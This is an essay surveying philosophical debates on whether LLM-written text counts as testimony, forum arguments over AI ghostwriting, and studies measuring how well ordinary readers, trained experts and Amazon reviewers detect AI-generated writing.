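TsviBT claims that no mind produces LLM text, so whatever a model writes is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". The argument rests partly on a list of things TsviBT says LLMs do not do, such as running experiments and correcting themselves. Readers disputed the list at once, and one pointed out that GPT-5 wrote code and corrected its own work when given a hard enough scientific task. Models have since become much better at long investigations, so this part of the argument is out of date, whether or not the models have minds.

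Philosophers who ask whether a model can assert anything disagree partly about what assertion requires. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and that others must be able to sanction the speaker. They think models trained for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) also denies that present models assert, but allows that they may transmit knowledge in another way. Others place chatbots somewhere between asserting and not asserting. Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots*, call them "proto-assertors", while Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, regards them as genuine participants in language but not fully responsible speakers.

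A commenter under the essay made the weaker claim that even if LLMs are minds, the text they generate "is not your testimony". If Maria asks her brother to write about her week in hospital and posts his account as her own, readers are not hearing from Maria, even though her brother has a mind. The LessWrong curator who recommended the essay disagreed with some of its broader claims about missing "mental elements", but thought that the rest did not rely on them and that most of the reasons would still hold if LLM output improved. Another reader had long been just as uninterested in arguments that people construct for positions they don't hold, but saw the resemblance to LLM text only after reading the essay.

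### Giving one's word and having a good record

TsviBT's points about reputation and questions belong to an older debate about why we are entitled to believe what others tell us. On the assurance view, a speaker offers a kind of guarantee. *Getting Told and Being Believed* (Moran, 2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. A footprint is evidence because nobody left it to convince us, but speakers choose their words to be believed, so statements treated as evidence look like "doctored evidence". On Moran's account, a statement is a reason for belief because the speaker openly takes responsibility for its truth.

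Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes the mechanism in more detail. Suppose Sue tells Adam that it is noon. She intends him to gain a reason to believe it simply by recognising that she intends to give him one, though other information can defeat that reason. If Adam understands her but acts as if she had given him no reason, he slights her, whereas someone who overhears Sue and ignores her does not. In return, Sue takes on an obligation to Adam. If anyone challenges the claim, he can expect her to produce a reason for it, and if she cannot, she has misled him.

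On this view, a text that nobody vouches for offers readers no assurance, however accurate it is. But a person who posts generated text under their own name, as if telling readers something, invites their trust. That person wrongs readers if they have not read the text closely enough to defend it, even if every sentence is true. Hinchman also notes that if Adam has seen Sue bang her watch on a lamp-post, he can doubt the watch without slighting her. Similarly, a reader may distrust a chatbot's draft without thinking the person who posted it dishonest.

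The rival view, reductionism, treats testimony much like other evidence. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, traces it to David Hume, who thought we trust witnesses because we have observed the "usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". DuVall also discusses the contemporary philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who thinks a hearer should always assess whether the speaker is sincere and competent. If a friend reports seeing flying saucers, the hearer should look for the best explanation, which may be that the friend is joking, has gone mad or really saw them.

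For a reductionist, it matters much less that nobody gave their word. People sensibly rely on thermometers, which give no assurances. Readers need to know how reliable the whole process that produced the text has been, including any checking by the person who posted it. A careful person may be more reliable with a model than without one. But readers rarely know which model a stranger used or how much the stranger checked, and developers keep replacing the models. DuVall concludes that an LLM can count as a credible expert in limited circumstances but not as a credible ordinary testifier.

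Another disagreement is about whether speakers must believe what they say for others to learn from it. According to Philosophy Now's review of *Learning from Words*, Jennifer Lackey holds that a speaker's statements matter more for conveying knowledge than the speaker's beliefs. Her best-known example is a creationist who teaches evolution accurately. The pupils seem to learn about evolution despite the teacher's disbelief, so perhaps readers can also learn from a program that believes nothing. Critics of the example reply that the teacher got the material from people who did know. Models also learned from what people wrote, but *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that this is a reason to trust a model's output only if the corrections people made to one another's claims survive the training.

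Lackey has also used cases of eavesdropping against the assurance view, because an eavesdropper seems to learn as much as the person addressed. Hinchman allows that a writer can address the readers of a particular journal, which presumably covers the members of a forum too. Somebody who finds a forum thread through a search engine years later is more like an eavesdropper, and the author may no longer be around to answer questions. For that reader, the reliability of the text matters more than the author's invitation to trust it. While the author is still around, though, a reductionist also has a reason to care about accountability, because people who will have to defend a claim are more likely to check it.

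### "Who does the actual 'typing' is irrelevant"

Many people reject the idea that readers should care who chose the words, and several said so in May 2026 in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on Tremlett and Francis's *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026). Dawn Drescher wanted the ideas in a post to be good and considered the typing irrelevant. Brad West said that several rounds of discussion and redrafting with a chatbot conveyed his ideas well, much faster than he could alone, and allowed "contributions that otherwise just would not have happened".

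Nick Laing took the opposite position. He didn't mind an LLM doing most of the brainstorming, research and structuring, as long as a person wrote the words. West thought this drew the line in the wrong place. Under Laing's standard, someone could put a chatbot's mistaken research into their own words and the text would be acceptable, but it would not be if they had checked every fact and repeatedly revised the wording with a model.

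West is right if the aim is to keep errors out, but Laing replied that he wanted "genuine unfiltered human interaction" and that the sameness of AI writing was a secondary problem. He thought readers could judge the quality of an argument for themselves but could not tell whose words they were reading. He was too optimistic about the first part, since readers often cannot check the facts an argument relies on. His argument still holds because it does not depend on voice being evidence of anything. A reader who wants contact with another person does not get it from AI writing, even if the writing is accurate.

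Laing was willing to give up some decent contributions to keep human voices on the forum. Part of that loss would fall on people who find writing hard. A Dutch reader of TsviBT's essay described a directness that foreign readers took badly, and compared an LLM that adjusts the tone to a translator. On the EA Forum, David T said he would rather read a non-native speaker's own thoughts with some grammatical errors than have them mixed with vaguely similar ideas from a model, but writers cannot count on every reader being that generous.

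Drescher also pointed out that ghostwriting is nothing new. Busy senior researchers sometimes talk through a topic with junior colleagues, who then write it up. The blog post *Assisted Authorship* argues that people who write alone are the exception, and cites J. R. Moehringer, who ghostwrote the tennis player Andre Agassi's memoir *Open*. Laing replied that he thinks ghostwriting is wrong too. One of TsviBT's readers suggested that passing off a ghostwriter's work as one's own had always been bad manners, but caused little trouble because ghostwriters are expensive.

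The comparison depends on what the ghostwriter does and what readers know. In Drescher's example, the junior researchers understand the subject, so they can notice when something doesn't make sense and go back to ask. A model may instead fill the gap with something plausible. Ludwig explains in *Proxy Assertion* that a spokesperson can make a statement for somebody only if that person has authorised it and the audience understands the arrangement. People who buy a sports star's memoir more or less understand this arrangement, but readers of a forum post usually assume that the person named at the top wrote it.

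*AnchoredAI* (2025) mentions a study in which participants were more willing to credit human ghostwriters than AI. *I, Robot?* (2025), a paper on AI communication aids for disabled people, notes that users often do not feel they wrote AI-generated text but declare themselves its authors anyway. These findings do not show that such attitudes are justified. Still, someone who defends AI ghostwriting by comparing it to human ghostwriting should perhaps also credit the AI.

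### Four kinds of text

A LessWrong reader tested TsviBT's argument on two imaginary posts. One contains stories about human rights abuses, collected by interviewing Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. The other gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a mathematical claim about every positive whole number. If both posts turned out to be LLM output, the stories would become worthless, but the number would still disprove the conjecture.

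TsviBT's case is most convincing for personal stories. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) examined what models write about themselves, including diaries in which they often describe a human way of life. She argues that such text can be evidence for what it reports only if it meets conditions of reference and causation, which roughly means that the words are about a real subject and the facts helped produce them. The veterans' stories fail both conditions if a model invented them. A generated story might match a real veteran's experience by chance, but readers would have no reason to think so. Drescher's principle helps little here, because much of what a story offers is that it happened to somebody.

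A product review is a small personal story with a practical purpose. Readers of a rucksack review need to know that the reviewer carried the rucksack and that the strap really broke, but they hardly need to know who worded the review. If a buyer gives a model those facts and checks the result, the review is still useful, though readers can no longer tell from the wording how annoyed the buyer was. Readers also rely on the number of reviews. Ten buyers reporting broken straps are good evidence of a bad strap, but ten reviews that one person prompted a model to write give only that person's account.

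How much the source of a technical explanation matters depends on the harm a mistake could do. Somebody who wants to know why a spreadsheet formula returns an error can try a correction on a copy of the file, and it doesn't matter who suggested it. But a person who asks whether two medicines are safe together should not find out by experiment. They need a source with a good record, or a knowledgeable person who will admit to not knowing the answer. TsviBT found in 2025 that people asked about a specialised subject generally admit ignorance, while LLMs were much more likely to give a misleading summary.

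A formal proof comes closest to not needing an author. If a mathematician writes a proof in a language that a computer can check, a program can verify every step, and the result is the same whoever or whatever found the proof. Readers can therefore know that it is valid without knowing the thinking behind it. But the program checks only the statement it is given. Someone still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem announced in the title, and readers who cannot do that themselves have to take someone else's word for it. Mathematicians may also want to know how the author came up with the idea and what failed first, which a correct proof need not include.

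### A dictated draft

Suppose an author talks into a phone for twenty minutes, has a model turn the transcript into a post, reads the result carefully and agrees with every line. The ideas are the author's, but much of the wording is the model's. TsviBT concedes that the objection gets weaker the more a person edits the generated text, but this author may have changed very little because the model did a good job.

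The post is the author's testimony in the sense that matters to Moran and Hinchman, because the author tells readers that its claims are true, takes responsibility for them and can explain them. Approving and publishing a text is already a way of asserting it, as it is when somebody signs a letter that a secretary drafted, so Ludwig's requirements for a spokesperson do not apply. American free-speech law might support a similar conclusion. In one scenario in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms*, a journalist who drafts an opinion piece and has AI tighten the prose still counts as the speaker. An artist who chooses among unpredictable AI outputs counts as the speaker only for the selection and arrangement.

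Voice is another matter, as an invented post about repairing a bicycle's brakes shows:

| What the author dictated | What the model wrote | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "So what I did was, um, I took the wheel off first." | "I took the wheel off first." | Nothing that a reader would miss |
| "It screamed. People turned round in the street." | "The brakes were noticeably loud." | The scene has gone, and with it any sense of how loud |
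| "I think it was the pads, but I'd changed the cable that week too." | "New pads solved the problem." | The author's doubt and another possible cause have gone |
| "My brother-in-law swears by the cheap ones." | "Many cyclists recommend budget pads." | One relative has become a crowd |

A careful author would catch the last change. The change about the pads is easier to miss, because the author does believe that the pads were the cause, and the new sentence seems to say the same thing more neatly. Agreeing with a sentence is a weaker test than having to write it. Owen Cotton-Barratt said on the EA Forum that he had improved a short story by combining his own draft with a redraft by the chatbot Claude, but he thought LLMs were least likely to help when he needed to convey exactly how sure he was.

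Readers have to trust an author who says they carefully checked a generated text, because an author who didn't can say the same. Tremlett and Francis report seeing low-effort generated posts that opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited and endorsed them. On Freelancer.com, workers submitted most of an AI tool's drafts within a minute.

One remedy is to publish the dictation as well, though Laing might still prefer reading that to the finished text. A LessWrong user called Buck did something similar, posting his original draft after readers learned that he had used Claude to write a post. A commenter who had worried about two first-person passages in the post, including one about spending a lot of time unsupervised online as a teenager, found both in the draft word for word and accepted that they were honest.

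## The cues ordinary readers use, and how often they are right

Readers seldom see an author's rough draft, so they usually have to guess from the finished text whether a person wrote it. They rarely learn whether they guessed right. Someone who decides that a chatbot wrote a restaurant review, for example, never finds out if that was true. As a result, readers can keep using a bad rule for spotting AI for years.

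### From a hunch to a reason

Velasquez and Teston (2026), in *It's Giving AI*, asked 76 people to decide who or what had written the abstracts (short summaries) of research papers, and to explain their decisions. The title comes from a participant's remark that a text was "giving AI", slang for seeming like AI. American undergraduates had published the original abstracts before generative AI was widely used, and the researchers had ChatGPT4 or Google's Gemini rewrite some of them. Fifteen participants discussed the texts in small groups at Ohio State University, and 61 answered an online survey. All the participants worked or studied in higher education, and most had taught.

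A judgement typically began when something in the text caught a reader's attention. This "trigger", in the researchers' terms, produced a "felt sense", a hunch that people have before they can put it into words. When asked for reasons, participants connected the trigger with something they already believed. One participant noticed a dangling modifier, a phrase that seems to describe the wrong word, and took it as a sign of a human writer because they would not expect AI to make that mistake.

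The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a connecting belief a warrant, and the support for it backing. Backing for this warrant would be the share of student abstracts that contain dangling modifiers and the share of AI abstracts that do. Participants instead relied on their experience of marking essays or using chatbots, on articles they had read, and on rumours. One gave an opinion after admitting to "almost no experience reading AI".

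Some participants could not say what had prompted their judgement. One wrote, "It's hard to say exactly what tipped me off." Another found the opposite answer more plausible the longer they tried to explain their choice. Velasquez and Teston suspect that some participants decided first and found reasons afterwards, so the reasons people give may not be what persuaded them. People can still judge correctly without being able to explain how, as when they recognise a friend's voice on the phone. But unlike someone who mistakes a caller, readers who misjudge a post usually don't find out at once.

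Participants mentioned grammar and sentence structure most often, followed by the conventions of the genre and signs of personality. Different readers sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the same feature:

| Feature | Taken as a sign of a person | Taken as a sign of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Mistakes | Correct grammar throughout |
| Punctuation | Semicolons, which one reader had not seen AI use | Colons, dashes and semicolons, which another thought students could not manage |
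| Vocabulary | Heavy jargon, which one teacher often saw in students' work | "Delve", "leveraged", and terms that seemed too advanced for an undergraduate |
| Genre conventions | Following them, or breaking them | Following them, or breaking them |
| Opening | A rhetorical question | Nobody took the question this way |
| Personality | "Quirky" or natural wording | Wording that seemed distant or "soulless" |

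Rhetorical questions came up in five of the six groups and in 11 survey responses. They seem to have been a useful cue, since the abstracts that opened with one were apparently the students' own. But one participant pointed out that AI will write a rhetorical question if the prompt asks for it. Readers agreed most on personality, though they often could not say which words showed it.

Some readers had not settled whether good writing counts for or against a human author. Some participants became uncomfortable when they heard themselves treat mistakes as evidence that a student had written a text, because this was unflattering to students. One asked whether the group was assuming that the human had done "the best job" or had made the errors. A survey respondent wanted one abstract to be by a person because it was more engaging and better argued, but feared for the same reasons that AI had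 written it.

The list of cues comes from a study of abstracts, which leave less room for personality than forum posts do. The order of importance could easily be different for product reviews or personal stories. The researchers also did not formally check whether they would sort the comments the same way independently.

### What the tests found

Velasquez and Teston did not set out to measure accuracy, but the six discussion groups in their study could apparently perceive a difference between purely human and purely AI abstracts, and had trouble placing a mixed one. Each group had one abstract by a student, one by AI and one that combined the two, and had to match them with those descriptions. Only one group got all three right, which is what one would expect from guessing, since three abstracts can be matched in six ways. However, no group mistook the purely human abstract for the purely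 AI one or the reverse. A group that guessed would have an even chance of avoiding that mistake, so the chance of all six avoiding it by guessing is about 1 in 64.

Group discussion didn't always help. Four participants had the right answer at first, but three gave it up to compromise with their group.

In the survey, 40 of the 61 participants correctly identified both a human abstract and an AI one based on the same student's paper. Someone who knew there was one of each would be right half the time by guessing, so about 66% is a modest improvement. One respondent doubted that they could have identified either abstract on its own. Forum readers don't usually have a human version of a suspicious post to compare it with.

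Larger tests have mostly been less encouraging. The usual baseline is a 2023 study by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman in the journal PNAS, which asked a total of 4,600 participants in six experiments to identify AI-generated self-descriptions. According to Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, they were right 50 to 52% of the time, close to chance. Dibia also cites a 2021 study by Clark and colleagues, in which untrained readers could not distinguish human writing from the output of GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

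Readers sometimes do worse than chance. In Porter and Machery's 2024 study of poetry, they correctly judged whether a poem was written by a person or an AI 46.6% of the time, and they rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sears and Weisberg found something similar with short stories. In their first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes, and rated how much they liked it. The researchers told participants who had written the story, sometimes falsely. On average, readers thought the ChatGPT stories were better and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. The highest ratings went to AI stories that readers had been told a person wrote, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories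 are generated by AI* (2026).

Sears and Weisberg then tested detection in two experiments with 905 other participants. Each person read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that about 40% succeeded in one experiment and 52% in the other. Participants with experience of AI did better, but reading a lot of fiction did not help.

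A score of 40% is worse than guessing. If readers had noticed nothing relevant, about half would have picked the right story. Instead, about 60% chose the ChatGPT story as the human one, so something in the texts misled them. They called 40% of the AI stories and 60% of the human stories AI-written, which gives that verdict a likelihood ratio of two thirds. If one of these readers called a story AI-written, that would have been slight evidence that a person wrote it.

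Perhaps readers assumed that the better story was by a person. That would fit the ratings of both the poems and the stories, and a respondent to Velasquez and Teston's survey worried about the same assumption. But this doesn't justify reversing one's hunches, because the second experiment came out at 52%. The ratings also come from only three stories of each kind, so one weak or unusual human story could have affected them considerably.

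The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a less formal test on his blog with eight stories of about 350 words, some written by AI and the others by award-winning authors. Readers could not reliably tell which were which, and they preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. The respondents were not a random sample, but readers of a novelist's blog might be expected to do better than average. Stories this short also give a model little opportunity to contradict itself or lose track of the plot.

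Readers do better with some other kinds of writing. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and judged whether a person or an LLM had written each one. Their accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%, so they picked up on real differences but were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

It is unclear how well these figures apply to the newest models. Velasquez and Teston ran the survey part of their study in January 2025 with text from ChatGPT4, and published accounts of the short-story study mention ChatGPT but not the version. Better models can presumably write more convincing stories, but chatbots have also acquired a recognisable manner that people who use them daily may learn to notice.

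Accuracy scores also depend on the share of texts written by AI. Someone who can't detect AI at all and calls every text human will score 50% when half of the texts are by AI, and 90% on a forum where a tenth of them are. Participants in these tests also know to look for AI, while a person reading reviews to choose a kettle probably isn't thinking about who wrote them.

### Accusations in Amazon reviews

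Dibia looked at what people write when no researcher has asked them about AI. In late February and early March 2026, Dibia collected 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 bestselling books on Amazon. An LLM, GPT-5.2, scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and a score of at least 5 out of 10 counted as an accusation. The model was meant to ignore reviews that mentioned AI only because the book was about AI. Dibia then checked all 38 reviews the model flagged, along with 12 others, and disagreed with it about one.

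| Book category | Critical reviews | Reviews flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 37 | 13 | 35.1% |
| Gardening | 141 | 8 | 5.7% |
| Computer security | 111 | 6 | 5.4% |
| AI and semantics | 131 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Machine theory | 99 | 3 | 3.0% |
| Motivational self-help | 110 | 2 | 1.8% |
| Programming languages | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |
| American history | 130 | 1 | 0.8% |

The 35.1% for generative AI comes from 13 reviews of three books, and nine of those reviews are of a single self-published guide to making money with ChatGPT. Without that book, the share would be 4 out of 19, or 21%. Dibia's claim that suspicion appears in every category is also slightly too strong. On closer reading, neither of the two self-help reviews mentions AI, and one dates from 2018, when the reviewer could only have had a human ghostwriter in mind. Without them, 36 accusations remain.

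Many of these use "AI-generated" to complain about writing that seems shallow, repetitive or formulaic, which Dibia calls ambient suspicion. The suspicion was certainly mistaken in two cases, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer still said the text read "like copied from ChatGPT". All six accusations in computer security concerned study guides for professional certificates, which follow a published list of exam topics and would probably be formulaic whoever wrote them.

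A book's subject seems to affect whether readers blame AI for shallow content. Among reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was in one of the three categories about AI, compared with 4.4% for gardening, history and self-help. The categories about AI may contain more AI-written books, so the difference doesn't prove that the topic itself made reviewers suspect AI.

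Other reviewers cited concrete evidence, saying that the author of a gardening guide did not exist or that a book was "filled with GPT responses". A reviewer of a colouring book mistook a figure on a tree stump for a carrot because leaves were growing out of its head. Dibia calls suspicion corroborated when several reviewers accuse the same book and cite evidence of this kind. Eight books drew at least two accusations, and four of those had such evidence.

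Suspicion deserves more weight when it is corroborated, but the corroboration can be weaker than it looks. Amazon reviewers can read earlier reviews, so if three make the same accusation, the first may have persuaded the other two. An odd picture, such as the food delivery whistleblower's badge, is better evidence about the pictures than about the words. A chatbot's reply pasted into a chapter is much stronger evidence about the text around it, though a book about ChatGPT might print such replies as examples.

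Concrete evidence was uncommon. Of the 36 accusations, four relied mainly on visible AI output and three on doubts that the author existed. Eight relied on the style of the prose, seven on shallow content, four on poor writing and two on factual errors. Seven gave no evidence. The remaining reviewer had read a well-known gardening writer for years and thought that the new book "doesn't read like her at all". This is the use of voice described earlier, which requires familiarity with the writer's previous work.

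Nobody knows how many of the 36 were right, because the true authorship is unknown for all but the two older books. The percentages therefore measure only how often people voice suspicion. The category with the most accusations may contain the most AI writing. Self-published books attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers, which is consistent with that explanation but could also reflect lighter editing. The sample also consists of prominent complaints, chosen from the reviews that Amazon ranks as most helpful, and about half of them gave one star. Satisfied readers may have had suspicions they didn't mention, or no suspicions at all.

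### Typos

Advice on recognising human writing often mentions typos, informality, jokes, personal stories and specific details. Following Spence's model, readers could judge each cue by how much effort it would take to fake.

Typos are easy to fake, since a poster can ask a model to include a few or delete a letter by hand. Suppose 30 of 100 human comments contain a typo, compared with 3 of 100 AI comments. A typo is then good evidence that a person wrote the comment, because it is ten times as common in human comments. But if posters add a typo to 25 of the AI comments, about 27 of the 100 will contain one, and the cue will be almost useless. Correct spelling is weak evidence of AI even when nobody fakes typos, since 70 of the human comments have none either.

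Readers also disagree about what mistakes mean. Velasquez and Teston's participants relied on them so heavily that some seemed unsure how to judge abstracts that contained none. In a study by Russell and colleagues that Dibia cites, people who often used LLMs likewise described AI text as usually grammatically perfect. But four of the Amazon accusations rested mainly on poor writing. One reviewer thought a security guide was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language".

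The difference may come from what readers expect. A teacher expects students to make mistakes, so a flawless page seems odd. Someone who buys a book expects an editor to have corrected it, and takes any remaining mistakes as a sign that nobody read it. A typo in a forum comment is more like a typo in a student's work. But if forum users began to reward typos, people who proofread would look more suspicious than people who don't, and readers would have to put up with more typos.

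### Informal tone

A few extra words in the prompt can make a language model write informally. It can use contractions, begin sentences with "honestly" and leave out capital letters if that is how people write on the forum. A poster who wants a closer match can paste in some popular comments as examples.

None of Velasquez and Teston's participants associated AI with writing they called natural or human-sounding. The study did not test how often informal wording comes from a person, and academic abstracts would be poorly suited to such a test. The self-presentations in the PNAS experiments are closer to ordinary online writing, and people could not tell which ones were generated.

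Using informality as a test can also be unfair to people who write formally, whether from habit or because they learned English at school or from textbooks. To avoid suspicion, they would have to change how they write, which is harder than prompting a chatbot to sound informal.

A change of tone can be more informative than the tone itself. Reddit users found this when they compared the supposed whistleblower's post with the poster's replies to comments. Someone using a chatbot could avoid that contrast by running every reply through it too, which is easy but takes a little more care.

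### Humour

One of Velasquez and Teston's participants said that "AI is not clever", and others counted quirky phrasing as human. People who share this view will take a good joke as a sign that a person wrote the text. However, anyone can ask a model for jokes, and getting ten takes hardly more effort than getting one.

Choosing the best of the ten is harder. A poster with no sense of humour cannot tell which one the forum will enjoy, and may well pick a pun that everybody has heard. A joke that works is therefore some evidence that a person with reasonable taste looked at the text, but weaker evidence that this person wrote it. In the short-story results, readers found ChatGPT's fiction more engaging than the human stories, which is another reason for caution, though engaging fiction need not be funny.

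Jokes that rely on a community's history take somewhat more work to imitate. If regular members still laugh about a disastrous group order of tent pegs, an outsider must find out about it before asking a model to mention it. A poster could instead give the model a few old threads to read, but many people who want to post quickly won't bother. Newcomers who write their own comments won't know about the tent pegs either, so the absence of such jokes is very weak evidence that a model wrote a comment.

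### Anecdotes

A model can write a personal story about a grandmother, a burst pipe or a difficult week at work as easily as it can write a general statement, and the poster need not have experienced any of these things. Such stories are still perhaps the most tempting cue that a person wrote a text, because they seem to require real experience.

This may help explain why readers found self-presentations so difficult to judge. Real profiles use "I" often, and many mention a partner or children, so generated profiles tend to do the same. A reader who trusts a profile because it mentions two daughters is relying on a detail that a model can add to any profile.

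Generated profiles are harder to recognize when someone selects among them. A person can generate 20 profiles, discard those that sound stiff and publish the one with the most convincing details about family. If readers consistently take certain personal details as signs of a human writer, selecting for those details could make a generated profile seem more human than a typical real one. A test that uses the model's first output may therefore overestimate how well readers would recognize profiles chosen to deceive them.

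Follow-up questions can make a review somewhat harder to fake. If a reviewer says that a pushchair's wheel came off in the rain, another parent might ask which wheel it was, but a model will answer that too. It is harder to fake evidence from outside the conversation, such as a shop's record of the purchase or several years of earlier posts that mention the same child.

### Specific detail

Vagueness is a common reason for suspicion. Seven of the Amazon accusations rested mainly on shallow or generic content, and some of the others also mentioned it. One of Velasquez and Teston's respondents gave an abstract credit for naming actual researchers. But people also write vague reviews, such as "great product, works well."

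How much effort it takes to include a specific detail depends on where the detail comes from. If it is already on the page, a model can repeat it, as Freelancer.com's AI tool did with the job descriptions.

The model can invent a missing detail, but a reader may notice if it is wrong. One Amazon reviewer knew enough about plants to notice that a guide to them had photographs of the wrong ones, just as the engineer knew enough about the subject to find mistakes in the whistleblower's report.

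Details are most useful when people can easily check them. Suppose a campsite reviewer writes that the tap by the second gate has been broken since Tuesday. Anyone staying there can try it, so a person who invented the review could quickly be contradicted. That risk matters if they want to keep posting under the same name, but hardly at all if they opened the account that morning. If the tap is broken, the other campers have learned something useful, even if the reviewer asked a chatbot to write the sentence.

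## What experienced readers and detection software notice, and how accurate they are

Most people do little better than chance at telling AI text from human text, but a few do much better, and so does some software.

### Nine readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read articles and decide whether a person or an LLM had written each one. People had written 150 of the articles, short English non-fiction pieces from eight American publications, including The New York Times and National Geographic. For each of these, the researchers asked an LLM to write an article from the title, subtitle and approximate length.

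The 300 articles formed five batches of 60, half written by people and half by AI. Readers did not see the titles or know that the articles came in pairs. They judged whether a person or AI wrote each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. Nobody told them which answers were right.

GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four readers who did not use LLMs for writing caught 56.7% of them, but also called 51.7% of the human articles AI-written. Their verdict of "AI" therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. The other five readers, who often used LLMs to write or edit, caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% or 4.0% of the human ones (the paper gives both figures).

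Only these five, whom the researchers call experts, read the remaining batches:

| Batch | Source of the AI articles | AI articles caught, average | Human articles wrongly flagged, average | AI articles caught by the weakest expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| 2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | GPT-4o, with every sentence paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 86.7% |
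| 4 | o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | o1-pro, with instructions to avoid the experts' clues | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0% |

OpenAI released o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers, while the experiments were under way. For the last batch, the researchers paid each expert $45 to list the clues they looked for and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They gave o1-pro the guidebook and told it to write articles that a reader using the guidebook would not recognize as AI-written.

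The experts were most accurate as a group. The majority vote of the five was wrong about one of the 300 articles, an o1-pro text that they judged to be human-written. In the last batch, one expert caught none of the AI articles, but the other four each caught at least 86.7%, and the majority was right every time.

### What the experts noticed

Both groups paid attention to vocabulary, but the non-experts took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the chatbots of the time overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts expected people's grammar to be more correct than AI's, but the experts had noticed that people make more mistakes. Non-experts also tended to attribute anything in a neutral tone to AI. That is a poor rule for journalism, since reporters usually try to sound neutral, and it led to many false accusations.

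The researchers had GPT-4o sort the experts' explanations by the clues they mentioned. Vocabulary came up in 53.1% of them and sentence structure in 35.9%, often because an article kept listing things in threes. Grammar and punctuation came up in 24.8%, and originality in 23.7%. Quotations came up in 22.3%, since the people the models invented tended to sound like each other and much like the article, with the same polish.

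Each expert favoured different clues, which helps explain why the vote worked so well. Only one noticed how often the same names recurred. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Another concentrated on whether the quotations sounded like speech. With o1-pro, the experts paid more attention to signs of a human writer. For example, reporters repeat "says", while the model often used alternatives such as "notes" and "explains".

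Relying on vocabulary also caused mistakes. When experts wrongly labeled a human article as AI-written, 31% of their explanations mentioned word choice, typically because the journalist had used a word like "delve". One expert had never used Claude and relied heavily on spotting words typical of ChatGPT. This expert wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the second batch, after flagging none in the first.

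The expert whom o1-pro fooled was a British copy editor who used ChatGPT daily. This reader caught 26 of the 30 AI articles in the first batch, all 30 in the second and 28 in the third, but only five in the fourth and none in the fifth. The reader had begun to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of human writing, and o1-pro used them freely. None of this reader's explanations for the second and third batches mentioned informality, but two thirds of those for the fourth did. A reader who is good at spotting one model's writing may therefore fail with the next model's, and may not notice without feedback.

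### How the researchers found their experts

The way the researchers recruited their experts makes less certain the paper title's suggestion that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are generally good at spotting AI text. They began with five readers, and only one, who edited AI text every day, did well. They then tested ten more people who had worked as writers or editors and had edited AI text, using five articles that most of the original readers had got wrong. The five applicants who got at least four right went on to the full first batch, and the researchers kept the four who scored at least 90%.

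Only four of ten people with the right background qualified, although the short test was deliberately hard. The first batch also served as the entrance exam, so the 92.7% partly reflects the selection. In the other four batches, which give a fairer estimate, the experts caught an average of 85.5% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human ones. That is still far better than the non-experts did. The experts' majority vote got one of these 240 articles wrong, which was its only mistake.

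One of the four non-experts used chatbots every day, but worked in finance and operations. People may learn to recognise AI prose by editing it rather than just by using a chatbot, though one person is weak evidence. A larger study could recruit people by background alone and report everyone's scores to show how common the skill is.

The models date from 2024, and the human articles were professionally edited American journalism. Forum comments are shorter and less polished. In a pilot test with stories from Reddit, the non-experts caught 62.5% of the AI stories, somewhat more than with the articles. Russell and colleagues attribute the higher rate to superficial differences, since Reddit authors wrote "u" for "you", typed in capitals and swore, and nobody had asked the model to do the same.

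### Can readers learn to do it?

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether feedback helps people recognize AI-generated text. They showed 254 native speakers of Czech 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long. In each pair, one passage came from a real text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants had to pick the human one, so guessing would score about 50%. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they had been right.

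Participants who received feedback scored 65.1%, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. The 65.1% includes the early pairs, when participants had hardly begun to learn. They had to work out what to look for without any clues from the researchers.

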